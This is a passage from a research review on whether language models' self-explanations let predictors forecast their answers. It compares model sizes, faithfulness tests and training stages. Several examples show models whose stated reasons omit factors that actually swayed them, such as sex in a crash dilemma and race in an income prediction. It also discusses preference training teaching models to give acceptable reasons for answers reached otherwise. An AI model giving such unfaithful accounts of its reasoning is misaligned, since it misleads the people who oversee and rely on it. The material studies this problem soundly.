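Someone who wants to predict a model's answers may care more about total accuracy with explanations than about NSG. Gemini 3 Flash ranks first on that measure, at 82.4%, although its NSG is only middling. The smallest models also do badly on total accuracy. With explanations, predictors were right about Qwen 3 0.6B 69.5% of the time, less often than they were about Qwen 3 8B without explanations.

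### Explanations that misled every predictor

An average gain can hide explanations that do harm. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrongly after reading it. They report the rate for two models from each family:

| Family | Low end of the range | High end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6B) | 7.4% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1B) | 6.2% (27B) |
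| GPT-5 | 8.4% (nano) | 7.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

The smallest Qwen and Gemma models misled all five predictors about twice as often as the largest. The proprietary models show no consistent pattern. Opus has a lower rate than Haiku, but Gemini 3 Pro has a higher rate than Flash, and both differences exceed the margin of error. The rates for the two GPT-5 models are too close to distinguish.

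"Highly misleading" is a strong name for this measure, because a case can count even if the predictors would also have guessed wrong without the explanation. In some of these cases, the model may be hard to predict whatever explanation it gives. But the predictors do tend to be wrong on the same pairs. Depending on the model, between a third and a half of all their wrong guesses came from pairs on which all five were wrong. Replacing one predictor with another would probably not prevent many of these errors.

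In one example, a car can drive straight into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to drive straight on, saying that a car should not actively harm people. GPT-5.2 made the same choice for a similar reason. When the men and women changed places, both models chose to swerve. The men died both times, but neither explanation gave sex as a reason.

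In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female manager earned more than $50,000. It explained that her occupation was the dominant factor and did not mention race or marital status. It then predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job, education and hours did not earn more than $50,000.

The overall pattern gives little support to the idea that the models are concealing bias, although these examples suggest it. On the income task, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but about equally common whether or not they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues therefore think most of these failures come from the difficulty of putting complicated reasons into words.

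### Later models

Mayne and colleagues ran the proprietary models in January 2026, and developers have since released more capable ones. The research organisation Epoch AI lists GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 among the leading models released between February and June. Nobody appears to have published NSG scores for them.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), the closest later measurement, gives less encouraging results. It tests explanations from Qwen 3 8B and the newer Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters. The test cases come from an automated investigator that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real user prompts, and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's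 parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

A predictor in this test must judge whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Without special training, neither Qwen model's explanations helped any of five predictors, the strongest of which was Claude Opus 4.8.

Both studies tested Qwen 3 8B. Its explanations removed 29% of the predictors' errors on Mayne and colleagues' tasks but gave no benefit in Karvonen and colleagues' study, so much of the difference must come from the test. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the model with its reasoning mode off, but they suggest that the kind of task may explain the difference.

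Each record in Mayne and colleagues' study has 8 to 13 features, and a predictor can use an explanation that identifies the most important ones. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours for being unexpected, and a model may be unable to identify a parameter's name as the cause of its mistake. The edits that made no difference were also plausible, since the investigator had thought them worth testing. Since neither model's explanations helped, the test can't show whether the larger model would give better explanations on easier questions.

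## How far the ranking of models depends on the test

Explanations from Qwen 3 8B helped predictors in one study but not in another, so a model's score depends on the test. The ranking of models might too. The finding that the smallest models' explanations help least comes from a test with one panel of five predictors. The predictors always saw the model's first answer and had to predict its answer to a very similar case. Mayne and colleagues varied these conditions in other tests, but often for only a few of the 18 models.

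### Stronger and weaker predictors

The table compares the five predictors. NSG is calculated from the two accuracies. A false change is a case where the predictor forecast a new answer but the model repeated its first one.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | NSG | False changes without | False changes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 points | 34% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
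| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points | 33% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 points | 36% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 points | 24% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 points | 23% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

The two stronger predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5 points, and the other three gained 11 to 12. As in Hong and Roth's study, this is mainly because the stronger predictors guessed better without explanations and so had less room to improve. But that can't be the whole reason, because NSG adjusts for the room to improve and is still about ten points lower for those two. An explanation of a single case may seldom prevent the mistakes that a strong predictor still makes.

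The comparison is slightly uneven because the figures for each open predictor rest on about 122,000 predictions, while those for each of the stronger two rest on about 20,000, which suggests that they cover only the three GPT-5 models. A comparison across all 18 models would probably show a wider gap. The gain averaged 8.3 points over all 18 models and all five predictors, which implies an average of only about 4 points for the stronger two.

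Predictors can differ in how much they gain and still rank the models in the same order. Mayne and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when there is no agreement and 1 when the rankings are identical. W was 0.75 for the five predictors, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.69 between pairs of predictors. Most of the disagreement was about models in the middle of the ranking, whose scores are too close to separate.

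Averaging over several predictors makes the ranking steadier. W was 0.95 between panels of four predictors, 0.91 between panels of three and 0.86 between panels of two. Some of that agreement is automatic, since any two panels of four share three members. The smallest Qwen model's low rank does not seem to be due to the choice of predictors. Of the 90 combinations of predictor and model, only GPT-5 mini predicting Qwen 3 0.6B showed no positive gain.

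### Expecting too many changes

Without explanations, all five predictors predicted too often that the model would change its answer. Mayne and colleagues call this false-change bias. The wording of the task may encourage it, since the instructions draw attention to the difference between two nearly identical cases. Explanations roughly halved the error for the three open predictors and cut it by about a third for the other two.

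Part of the measured gain therefore comes from correcting a bias in the predictor, which could distort the ranking. Any text that argues for an answer might make a predictor more confident that the model will give that answer again, whatever reasons the text contains. Models that rarely change their answers would then show the largest gains.

Hong and Roth provide some evidence that this is not a full account. Their judges tended to make the opposite mistake of repeating the model's first answer too readily. GPT-4's explanations made the stronger judge repeat the first answer less often on all seven types of follow-up question, by 2 to 10 percentage points. If explanations only led predictors to repeat the first answer, the judge would have repeated it more often. But the tasks are very different, so the effect could still account for some of the gain on patient or employee records. Separate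 scores for cases where the model changed its answer and cases where it didn't would help to settle this.

### Hiding the model's first answer

Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline that gave predictors less information about the six Qwen 3 models. Three predictors saw only the second question, so the gain includes what they learned from the first question and the model's answer to it, as well as from the explanation. The gain was positive for every model, but Qwen 3 0.6B went from the smallest gain to the largest.

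Qwen 3 0.6B gives the same one of the two possible answers in almost every case. Predictors don't expect this, so they do badly when they know nothing about the model. They then learn a great deal from seeing a single answer, before they read any explanation.

The bank task shows how large the difference can be. Its prompt states that only 10% of customers took out a term deposit. GPT-5 mini, one of the three predictors, answered 83.9% of these questions correctly, while Qwen 3 0.6B answered 24.4% correctly and Qwen 3 14B 84.7%. Two models agree on a yes/no question only when both are right or both are wrong. If GPT-5 mini had used its own answers as its predictions, it would therefore have matched at most about 40% of the 0.6B model's answers, but at least about 69% of the 14B model's.

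The standard baseline is better for judging explanations because it isolates what they add to the answer. The barer baseline is better for measuring how much someone can learn from a single worked example of a model's behaviour. The reversal therefore doesn't contradict the original size pattern, but it limits the conclusions that pattern supports. A small model with a low NSG isn't necessarily hard to learn about, since its answers may be more informative than its explanations.

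### More distant questions and reworded prompts

The main test used pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues built new sets for Qwen 3 32B only, with limits of one, three and five differences, taking 500 pairs from each of the six tasks with records. NSG fell each time they raised the limit. This is unsurprising, because five changes can affect about half of a record's features, and reasons given for one patient apply less well to another who differs in age, cholesterol, blood pressure and two other respects.

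This experiment tested only one model, so it cannot show whether the ranking of models changes with distance. The advantage of larger models has been established only for close neighbours, and their explanations might keep or lose that advantage for distant cases.

The wording of the explained model's prompt mattered less. On three tasks, the experimenters varied the role they gave Qwen 3 32B, for example from diagnosis assistant to physician to cardiologist. NSG was 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, with no significant difference. But the 3.6-point spread is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking.

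Which questions test explanations best can also depend on the judge making the predictions. In Hong and Roth's study, the weaker judge usually gained most when the follow-up replaced a key term with a related one. For the stronger judge, changing a word such as "all" to "some" was among the changes that most reliably produced a gain.

### Predictors that answer from their own knowledge

A predictor can also score well by doing the explained model's task itself. Poché and colleagues studied this with small classifiers for news topics, professions, emotions and film reviews. In most versions of the test, the predictor first read 20 texts with the classifier's labels and sometimes explanations. It then had to label 20 new texts as the classifier would.

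The study used three kinds of explanation. Concepts are lists of words that describe patterns the classifier has learned. Attributions show how much each word in a text contributed to the classifier's label. Rationales are ordinary sentences justifying the label. A small language model wrote them because the classifiers can't write their own.

Concepts generally raised the accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4 by one to three points, but rationales did not reliably improve it. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest of the four predictors, mostly did worse with explanations.

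Predictors given only the class names still shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes on several datasets. Adding examples and explanations changed few predictions. Any two versions of the prompt led to the same label 77% to 90% of the time.

The clearest case was a set of IMDB film reviews, where the predictors judged the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's labels. Given only the class names, every predictor gave the true label more than 90% of the time. But the classifier had mislabelled half of these reviews, so the predictors matched it on only 45% to 53% of them, whatever the prompt.

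Poché and colleagues caution that the explanations may have contained little useful information, so these results don't prove that the predictors ignored them. Their predictors had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use reasoning, so stronger ones might behave differently.

Two simple remedies did not work well. Telling the predictor to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it disagreed, generally lowered the scores. Mayne and colleagues' prompts contain a similar instruction, so it may offer little protection. The other remedy was to replace class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the predictor couldn't answer from general knowledge. But an explanation can then score well by revealing which class is which. A dummy explanation that only named the class beat every real method in the comparison and scored 14 points higher than no explanation. The experimenters recommend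 including such a dummy, using several predictors, and choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks.

### Why large models look predictable

If a predictor partly answers for itself, it will do best on models that answer as it would. Accuracy alone produces some of this agreement. When two models make unrelated mistakes on yes/no questions, the chance that they agree is:

agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

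On two-choice questions, a predictor that is right 80% of the time would agree with a model that is right 55% of the time on 53% of questions, and with one that is right 90% of the time on 74%, if their errors are independent. The second model looks far more predictable, although the predictor uses no information about either model.

Capable models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more often models agree than their accuracy alone would predict. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, using two collections of multiple-choice questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, especially among instruction-tuned models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that models from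 the same developer share more errors.

The choice of predictor affects which models look predictable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested language models that judged which of two replies was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.07 between leading models and open-weight ones. A leading model used as a predictor might therefore predict other leading models more accurately than small open-weight ones, even if both groups' explanations were equally good.

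Measuring the gain in accuracy from explanations removes much of this problem, because the same predictor guesses with and without them, using the same background knowledge. Between Qwen 3 0.6B and Qwen 3 14B, predictors' accuracy rose by 12.6 points with explanations and by 7.2 points without them. Between Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 4B, the rises were 11.1 and 6.6 points. In both families, nearly 60% of the apparent benefit of size therefore occurred even without explanations. The remaining 5.4 and 4.5 points are the better estimate of how much size added to the explanations' usefulness.

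Subtracting the baseline does not make the comparison perfectly fair. When a predictor already agrees with a large model on the easy cases, explanations can help only on the rest, which may be unusually hard to explain. The lower NSG of the stronger predictors is consistent with this effect, which would make large models' explanations look less useful than they are and may be one reason NSG stops rising with size.

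A gain also doesn't show that the explanation revealed anything particular to the model, since Mayne and colleagues got most of the same benefit when they swapped in explanations from other models. That comparison covered only the top three models in each family. Adding the smaller Qwen models lowers the family's averages, and the size of the drop implies that the three smallest models had an NSG of only about 10% with other models' explanations, compared with about 15% with their own. For Gemma 3 1B, both figures come out at around 10%. Most of the substitute explanations came from more capable models, so poor writing can't be the main reason for the small models' low scores. Their answers are hard to predict from any ordinary argument about the case. If a model answers yes for nearly every patient, an explanation stating this would make its answers easy to predict, but a list of the patient's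 symptoms would not, even if a larger model wrote it well.

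## What other tests of faithfulness find about model size

Researchers also test faithfulness without asking anyone to predict a new answer, and people often cite four of these studies on whether size helps. Mayne and colleagues cite three of them and describe the effects of size as positive, mixed and negative. In the fourth, larger models mostly did worse. These results conflict less than they seem to, because two of the studies barely tested size and the tests measure different properties.

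### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

The largest study is by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. (Siegel is also an author of Mayne and colleagues' study.) They tested 75 models from 13 families. Nine of the families are open-weight and come in several sizes, from 0.5 billion parameters to at least 72 billion. The test works as follows:

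1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A program inserts a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb. A language model rates how natural the results sound, and the experimenters keep the top 5%.
3. The explained model answers and explains the altered question without seeing the original.
4. The experimenters check whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation contains the inserted word.

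They made 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets. In the first, the model decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The second contains common-sense questions with five options, and the third contains pairs of sentences in which one sentence is absurd.

In one example, a text describes a teacher warning her students to be quiet in a museum. Qwen 2.5 72B judged that this neither supported nor contradicted the statement that she wanted her class to enjoy the trip. When "enjoy" was changed to "exultantly enjoy", the model called the statement a contradiction and cited "exultantly" in its explanation. In another example, a man is sweeping the ground near a building. When the building was described as "greyish", the model switched to answering that he was outdoors, but its explanation did not mention the word.

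An early version of this test counted how many of the influential words appeared in the explanations. A model could score 100% by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore use the phi-CCT (phi Correlational Counterfactual Test), which is the correlation between two yes/no outcomes: whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The table shows invented results for 1,000 insertions.

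| | Word mentioned | Word not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | a = 60 | b = 40 | 100 |
| Answer unchanged | c = 270 | d = 630 | 900 |

phi = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here phi is 27,000 ÷ 141,063, or about 0.19. It would be 0 if influential words were no more likely than others to appear in the explanations, and 1 if the explanations mentioned all the influential words and no others.

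Phi also depends on how often the insertions change the answer. In the table, explanations mention 60% of influential words and 30% of the rest. With those rates, phi would be 0.30 if half of the insertions had changed the answer, but 0.08 if only 1.4% had, as happened with Qwen 2.5 72B on the absurd sentences. Two models whose explanations are equally selective can therefore get different scores. Long explanations also get low scores when influential words are rare, because they mention many words that made no difference.

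The F-AUROC (the F stands for faithfulness) avoids the first problem and reduces the second. Siegel and colleagues used five versions of the prompt to get explanations of different lengths from each instruction-tuned model. Each version gives one point on a graph, with the share of uninfluential words mentioned on the horizontal axis and the share of influential words mentioned on the vertical. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points, and runs from 0.5 for uninformative explanations to 1 for perfect ones. The invented model above scores 0.65 with a single point at 30% and 60%. If longer explanations added a second point at 60% and 90%, its score would rise to about 0.70.

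### The size trend

In every family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC than smaller ones, and Siegel and colleagues report that the other measures also improved with size. All the measures rose with accuracy on the original questions, and F-AUROC followed accuracy most closely. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect.

Across the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, when explanations mentioned the same share of uninfluential words, those from larger models mentioned more of the influential ones. This helps to rule out that larger models mention more influential words simply because they write more.

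The trend is less certain for the smallest models, some of which often failed to give a usable reply. A model that ignores instructions about length also gets a lower F-AUROC, so part of the rise may come from larger models following instructions better. Better instruction-following can't explain the whole trend, because the phi-CCT rises too.

Siegel and colleagues suggest that a capable model may score well without reporting anything about its own workings. On common-sense questions, its answers usually change for reasons that people would recognise, and it has learned in training to write explanations that people find convincing, so its explanations can match the real reasons by coincidence. A weaker model may change its answer because of a word like "greyish", which no sensible explanation would mention. Siegel and colleagues caution that the trend may not hold where people would disapprove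 of a model's real reasons.

### Mentioning a word and helping a reader predict

The word test can serve as a crude test of simulatability, in which someone reads the altered question, the model's answer and its explanation, then guesses whether removing the inserted word would change the answer. One simple rule is to guess yes if the explanation mentions the word and no otherwise. In the invented table, this rule gives 60 + 630 = 690 correct guesses out of 1,000, while always guessing no gives 900.

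Even among the 330 explanations that mention the inserted word, the word made a difference to the answer in only 60. A reader who knew how rarely inserted words matter would therefore always guess that the word made no difference, with or without the explanation, and the simulatability gain would be zero despite a phi of 0.19. So the trend Siegel and colleagues found is evidence that larger models' explanations contain more information about what influenced an answer, but it doesn't show that this information is enough to improve predictions.

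The test also only checks whether an explanation contains the inserted word. An explanation that dismisses the word as irrelevant therefore counts as mentioning it, while one that uses a synonym does not. Mayne and colleagues add that random insertions often produce irrelevant or unnatural questions.

### Comparing what drives the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, measure whether the same parts of the question influence both the answer and the explanation. Their method, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values, which divide credit for an outcome among everything that contributed to it. They hide different combinations of words in the question, record how the probability of the model's answer changes, and average these changes to give each word a share of the credit. They then repeat this using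 the probability of each word in the explanation, and average the results.

CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two sets of shares, which is 1 if they are proportional and can fall to −1 if they are opposed. If three words contribute 70%, 20% and 10% to the answer, but 10%, 20% and 70% to the explanation, the score is 0.18 ÷ 0.54, or about 0.33.

Parcalabescu and Frank saw no trend with model size and wrote that they could neither detect nor exclude one. Mayne and colleagues loosely describe these findings as "mixed". Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on 100 questions from each of five tasks, but their data could hardly have settled the matter, because only two model families came in more than one size, Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Falcon (7 and 40 billion). On three of the tasks, the larger Llama 2 chat model scored slightly higher than the smaller one for both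 chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations. From the smaller to the larger instruction-tuned Falcon model, the post-hoc score fell from 0.16 to 0.01 on one task and rose from 0.08 to 0.24 on another.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran seven existing tests on the same models. On a single dataset, Llama 2 7B appeared faithful on anywhere from 1% to 65% of questions, depending on the test. GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, often scored close to 0% or 100% because the tests' edits hardly changed its answers. They concluded that all the tests, including their own, measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanations are faithful.

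The later study by Siegel and colleagues is much better suited to finding a size trend, though it uses a different measure. It is also more relevant to simulatability, because CC-SHAP ignores the meaning of the explanation. An explanation could be based on the right words and still contain false claims about them, so even a clear trend in CC-SHAP wouldn't show that larger models are easier to predict from their explanations.

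### Changing one concept at a time

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests the influence of concepts, such as a patient's age or vital signs, instead of single words. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them removed or changed. The model being tested answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is how much removing or changing it shifts the distribution of answers. The question's faithfulness score is the correlation, across its concepts, between each concept's effect and how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered.

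One medical question describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state when she arrived at hospital had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations cited it. All of them cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

The table gives the average scores, with 90% credible intervals in brackets.

| Explained model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
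|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

GPT-3.5, the least advanced of the three models, has the highest score on both tasks, which is presumably what Mayne and colleagues mean by a negative effect of size. But the table can't support a conclusion about size, because each column is based on only 30 questions and the intervals overlap heavily. Matton and colleagues also compare "more advanced" models, not larger ones, and give no parameter counts.

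The scoring may also have disadvantaged the stronger models. If a model reaches the same answer whichever single fact is missing, every concept will have a tiny effect. On the question about the cheerleader, one of the largest effects on GPT-4o's answers was only 0.04. Matton and colleagues rescale the effects within each question before they calculate the correlation, so the order of several negligible effects can count as much as the order of several large ones. A model could score badly for not mentioning facts that made almost no difference.

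This test comes closest to what predictors needed in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, where the cases also differed in features such as age or occupation. If an explanation names the influential features, a reader knows which changes to watch for. The reader also needs to know in which direction and how strongly each feature affects the answer, which a correlation between effects and mentions doesn't measure. Mayne and colleagues also object that changing one concept at a time misses interactions between concepts.

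### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

The claim that larger models are less faithful comes mainly from Lanham, Chen and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They tested whether a model needs its chain-of-thought explanation to reach its answer. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, they inferred that the model had probably settled on it regardless of the reasoning.

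The results for a model with 175 billion parameters depended heavily on the task. Reasoning changed its answers to more than 60% of algebra problems but less than 10% of school science questions, most of which it could answer correctly without reasoning.

To compare sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model's answer differed with and without reasoning. They tested models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight multiple-choice tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the largest model's. On six tasks, it changed the 13-billion model's answer more often than that of any other size. Smaller models gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, so they may have been unable to use it. In a separate experiment on addition, reasoning made less difference for larger models and for easier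 sums.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three open families. They found a similar pattern in some of them but traced part of it to small models favouring particular letters. A model that always picks option A will give the same answer with and without reasoning, so it will appear to ignore its reasoning. To correct for this, they shuffled the options and measured how often the model picked the same letter again:

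normalized score = share of answers unchanged by reasoning ÷ share of letters unchanged by shuffling

A higher score is meant to indicate less faithful reasoning. After the correction, the smallest models no longer looked especially unfaithful. Larger Llama 2 models still relied less on their reasoning than smaller ones, but the corrected score had become largely a measure of accuracy, which explained 74% of its variation.

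The formula necessarily produces some link of this kind. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random scores 1, and so does one that always picks A. A model that is always right, with or without reasoning, scores 4, because shuffling leaves the correct answer at the same letter only a quarter of the time. Bentham and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a more accurate model's reasoning is automatically less faithful. Researchers still use tests of this kind. For example, *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) uses a version that compares answers with and without reasoning.

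### Why the results can all be true

Siegel and colleagues distinguish two meanings of faithfulness, which helps explain the disagreement. Reasoning is causally faithful if the answer depends on it. An explanation is explanatorily faithful if it correctly describes how the model decided, whether or not the model used it. Lanham and colleagues tested causal faithfulness, and acknowledge that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer may still be faithful.

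Suppose a large model can tell whether a patient probably has heart disease before it writes any reasoning. The reasoning then has no effect on the answer, so the model fails the test of dependence. But if it correctly writes that it gives most weight to chest pain during exercise, a reader can use that explanation to predict its judgement of the next patient. A small model might need its written steps to reach any answer, yet weigh the same symptoms differently each time. It would pass the test, but its explanations would not help a reader much in predicting its next answer.

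Mentioning an influential factor is also different from predicting the model's answers. An explanation can correctly name a patient's age as decisive without showing whether the model treats 50 as old. Another might state a rule that predicts most of the model's answers but omit the one unusual word that changed the answer being explained.

A larger model could therefore depend less on its written reasoning and mention more of the factors that influence it without readers getting any better at predicting it. This may partly explain why Siegel and colleagues found improvement with size in every family, while in Mayne and colleagues' study Gemma 3 levelled off at 4 billion parameters and Qwen 3 at about 14 billion. But the two studies have no models in common, so their results can't show whether the models whose explanations mention the most influential words also give the explanations that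 help predictors most.

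## What each stage of training changes

Training probably explains some differences that size can't, such as the gap between Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. Much of the debate concerns preference training.

### The argument against rewarding approval

Chen and colleagues found that plausible explanations were no more precise than implausible ones, and they drew a warning about RLHF from this. People who compare replies during RLHF will tend to prefer plausible explanations, so the model will learn to write more of them. If plausibility is unrelated to precision, this training won't make the explanations a better guide to the model's other answers.

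If people always pick the more plausible of two explanations, and plausibility is unrelated to precision, the explanations they choose will on average be as precise as the ones they reject. A reward model trained on those choices can't learn to favour precision. Human approval is therefore a poor target for anyone who wants explanations that predict a model's behaviour, and some researchers reward prediction directly.

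Preference training could still change simulatability, because it does more than select among explanations a model already writes. It also changes the model's answers, and precision depends on those as much as on the explanations. GPT-4's explanation about pork in Casablanca would have correctly predicted its later answer if GPT-4 had said that pork belly was hard to find there. Training that made a model's answers more consistent could therefore raise precision without changing its explanations. Training could also lower precision by teaching a model to give acceptable reasons for answers it reaches in some other way.

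OpenAI had already used RLHF on GPT-4, and probably on GPT-3.5, before Chen and colleagues tested them. If RLHF had removed most of the explanations that were both implausible and imprecise, the remaining ones might show no correlation between plausibility and precision even though the training had helped. Similarly, height is a poor guide to scoring among professional basketball players because teams have already selected for it.

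Chen and colleagues write only that optimizing for approval "may not be a sufficient solution". Finding out what training does requires comparing the same model before and after training.

### Olmo 3 from pretraining to reinforcement learning

Mayne and colleagues made such a comparison with Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. It comes in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in two branches. Think models write a long reasoning trace before they reply, and Instruct models don't. The developers released checkpoints from the following stages:

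| Checkpoint | What the training adds | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A very large general collection of text | All |
| Midtraining | Selected high-quality text, including instructions and reasoning traces | All |
| Base | Training on long contexts | All |
| Shared SFT | Example replies with reasoning traces | All |
| Instruct SFT | A further set of example replies, for models without extended reasoning | Instruct only |
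| DPO | Preference pairs, plus measures to shorten the output | Each branch separately |
| RLVR | Rewards for verifiably correct answers, in areas such as maths and coding | Each branch separately |
| Extended RLVR | A longer run of RLVR, released as Olmo 3.1 | 32B Think only |

NSG stayed flat or fell between pretraining and the base model, then rose through post-training in both branches and at both sizes. The 32B Think model reached its highest NSG, 34.3%, at its last checkpoint, after extended RLVR. That is close to the scores of Gemma 3 27B (34.9%) and Qwen 3 32B (35.6%) in the main experiment.

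The Instruct branch's one setback came at the Instruct SFT stage, which lowered NSG below that of the shared SFT checkpoint at both sizes. Two rounds of SFT on different examples had different effects, so "post-training" is too broad a label for whatever raises NSG. The Instruct models also lost their extended reasoning at this stage, which might explain the drop, but Gemma 3 27B does well without it.

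These results count against the idea that preference training badly damages explanations. If DPO had done so, the 32B Think model would probably not have scored highest at the end of training, unless RLVR repaired the damage. The results are weaker evidence about RLHF. DPO trains no separate reward model, and its preference labels need not come from people, whereas Chen and colleagues' argument is about human approval. The DPO stage also shortened Olmo's output, and a change in length can affect how much an explanation helps a predictor, regardless of what people think of the explanation.

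The high score after RLVR is harder to explain by what the training rewards. RLVR rewards only the answer, so the model gets no credit for explaining clearly why a patient probably has diabetes. If RLVR did raise NSG, it did so as a side effect, perhaps by making the model apply its stated reasons more consistently.

Each checkpoint has been through all the earlier training, so it is difficult to credit any one stage. RLVR, for example, might achieve little on a model that hadn't first had SFT and DPO. To separate the effects, researchers would have to train the same base model several times with a stage left out or moved. The two model sizes also had much the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general pattern than agreement between two unrelated families would be. Mayne and colleagues say that tests on other families would help to show whether the pattern is specific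 to Olmo 3.

### What the low starting point means

Some of the rise may come from the base models failing to do the task properly. Mayne and colleagues ran the base models without a chat template, the fixed layout that marks where a user's message ends and the reply begins. Without it, a base model may explain a diagnosis poorly because it hasn't treated the prompt as a request for an explanation.

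The midtraining data already contained instructions and reasoning traces, though without the special markers used in post-training. NSG didn't rise between pretraining and the base model, so training on many such examples was apparently not enough to raise it. Alternatively, the models may have learned something from these examples that they couldn't show until later training taught them the conversation format.

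Each stage also changes the answers that the model explains. If the early Olmo checkpoints give nearly the same answer every time, as Qwen 3 0.6B does, their NSG could rise once their answers start to depend on the details of each case, even if their explanations are no better written.

Mayne and colleagues' method of swapping explanations between models could separate these possibilities. On questions where the base model and the final model gave the same answer, a predictor could read the final model's explanation instead of the base model's. If it then predicted the base model's behaviour better, the problem was in the base model's explanations. If it didn't, the problem was in the base model's answers.

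### Pretrained and instruction-tuned pairs

A broader comparison is less favourable to tuning. In *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, the first version of their study of inserted words, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 31 pretrained models from eight families and the instruction-tuned version of each.

There were reasons to expect the tuned models to do better. A pretrained model will imitate the human explanations it has seen, but people may not solve a problem the way the model does. If tuned models have some access to their own workings, as Binder and colleagues (2025) claim, their explanations should fit their behaviour more closely. Siegel and colleagues also cite Yeo and colleagues, who found that tuned models gave more faithful explanations, though they studied only one model family and used the older test, on which a model can score well by mentioning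 everything.

The pretrained models received ten worked examples with explanations written by people. The tuned models received ten examples too, sometimes with the human explanations and sometimes with only the answers. They could also follow instructions about length, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

The tuned models had a higher phi-CCT (the correlation between whether an explanation mentions a word and whether that word changes the answer) than the pretrained models on the five-option common-sense questions, but a lower one on the questions about whether a statement follows from a text. On both tasks, the group with the higher score wrote shorter explanations. The pretrained models copied the length of the human examples, which were longer than the tuned models' explanations on the common-sense questions and shorter on the others.

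An invented example shows how length can decide such a comparison. Suppose that 10% of insertions change the answer, and that a model can write in two styles:

| Style | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Difference | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 40% | 15% | 25 points | 0.20 |
| Full | 75% | 45% | 30 points | 0.18 |

Explanations in the full style mention far more of the words that mattered than those in the brief style, but also three times as many that didn't. The full style separates the two kinds of word slightly better but has a lower phi. The choice between the styles depends on whether a reader minds omissions more than irrelevant words.

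Siegel and colleagues found that tuning mostly lets a model vary the length of its explanations. When they plotted mentions of influential words against mentions of irrelevant ones, a pretrained Qwen 2.5 model often lay close to the curve for its tuned counterpart at different explanation lengths, as if it were the same model with one style fixed. They conclude that there is limited evidence that tuning or prompting improves on what a pretrained model of similar size can do.

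The final version of the study has 34 pretrained and 41 tuned models. The extra tuned models are proprietary and were tested without a pretrained counterpart. The conclusion is the same, but this comparison is now in an appendix and no longer in the title.

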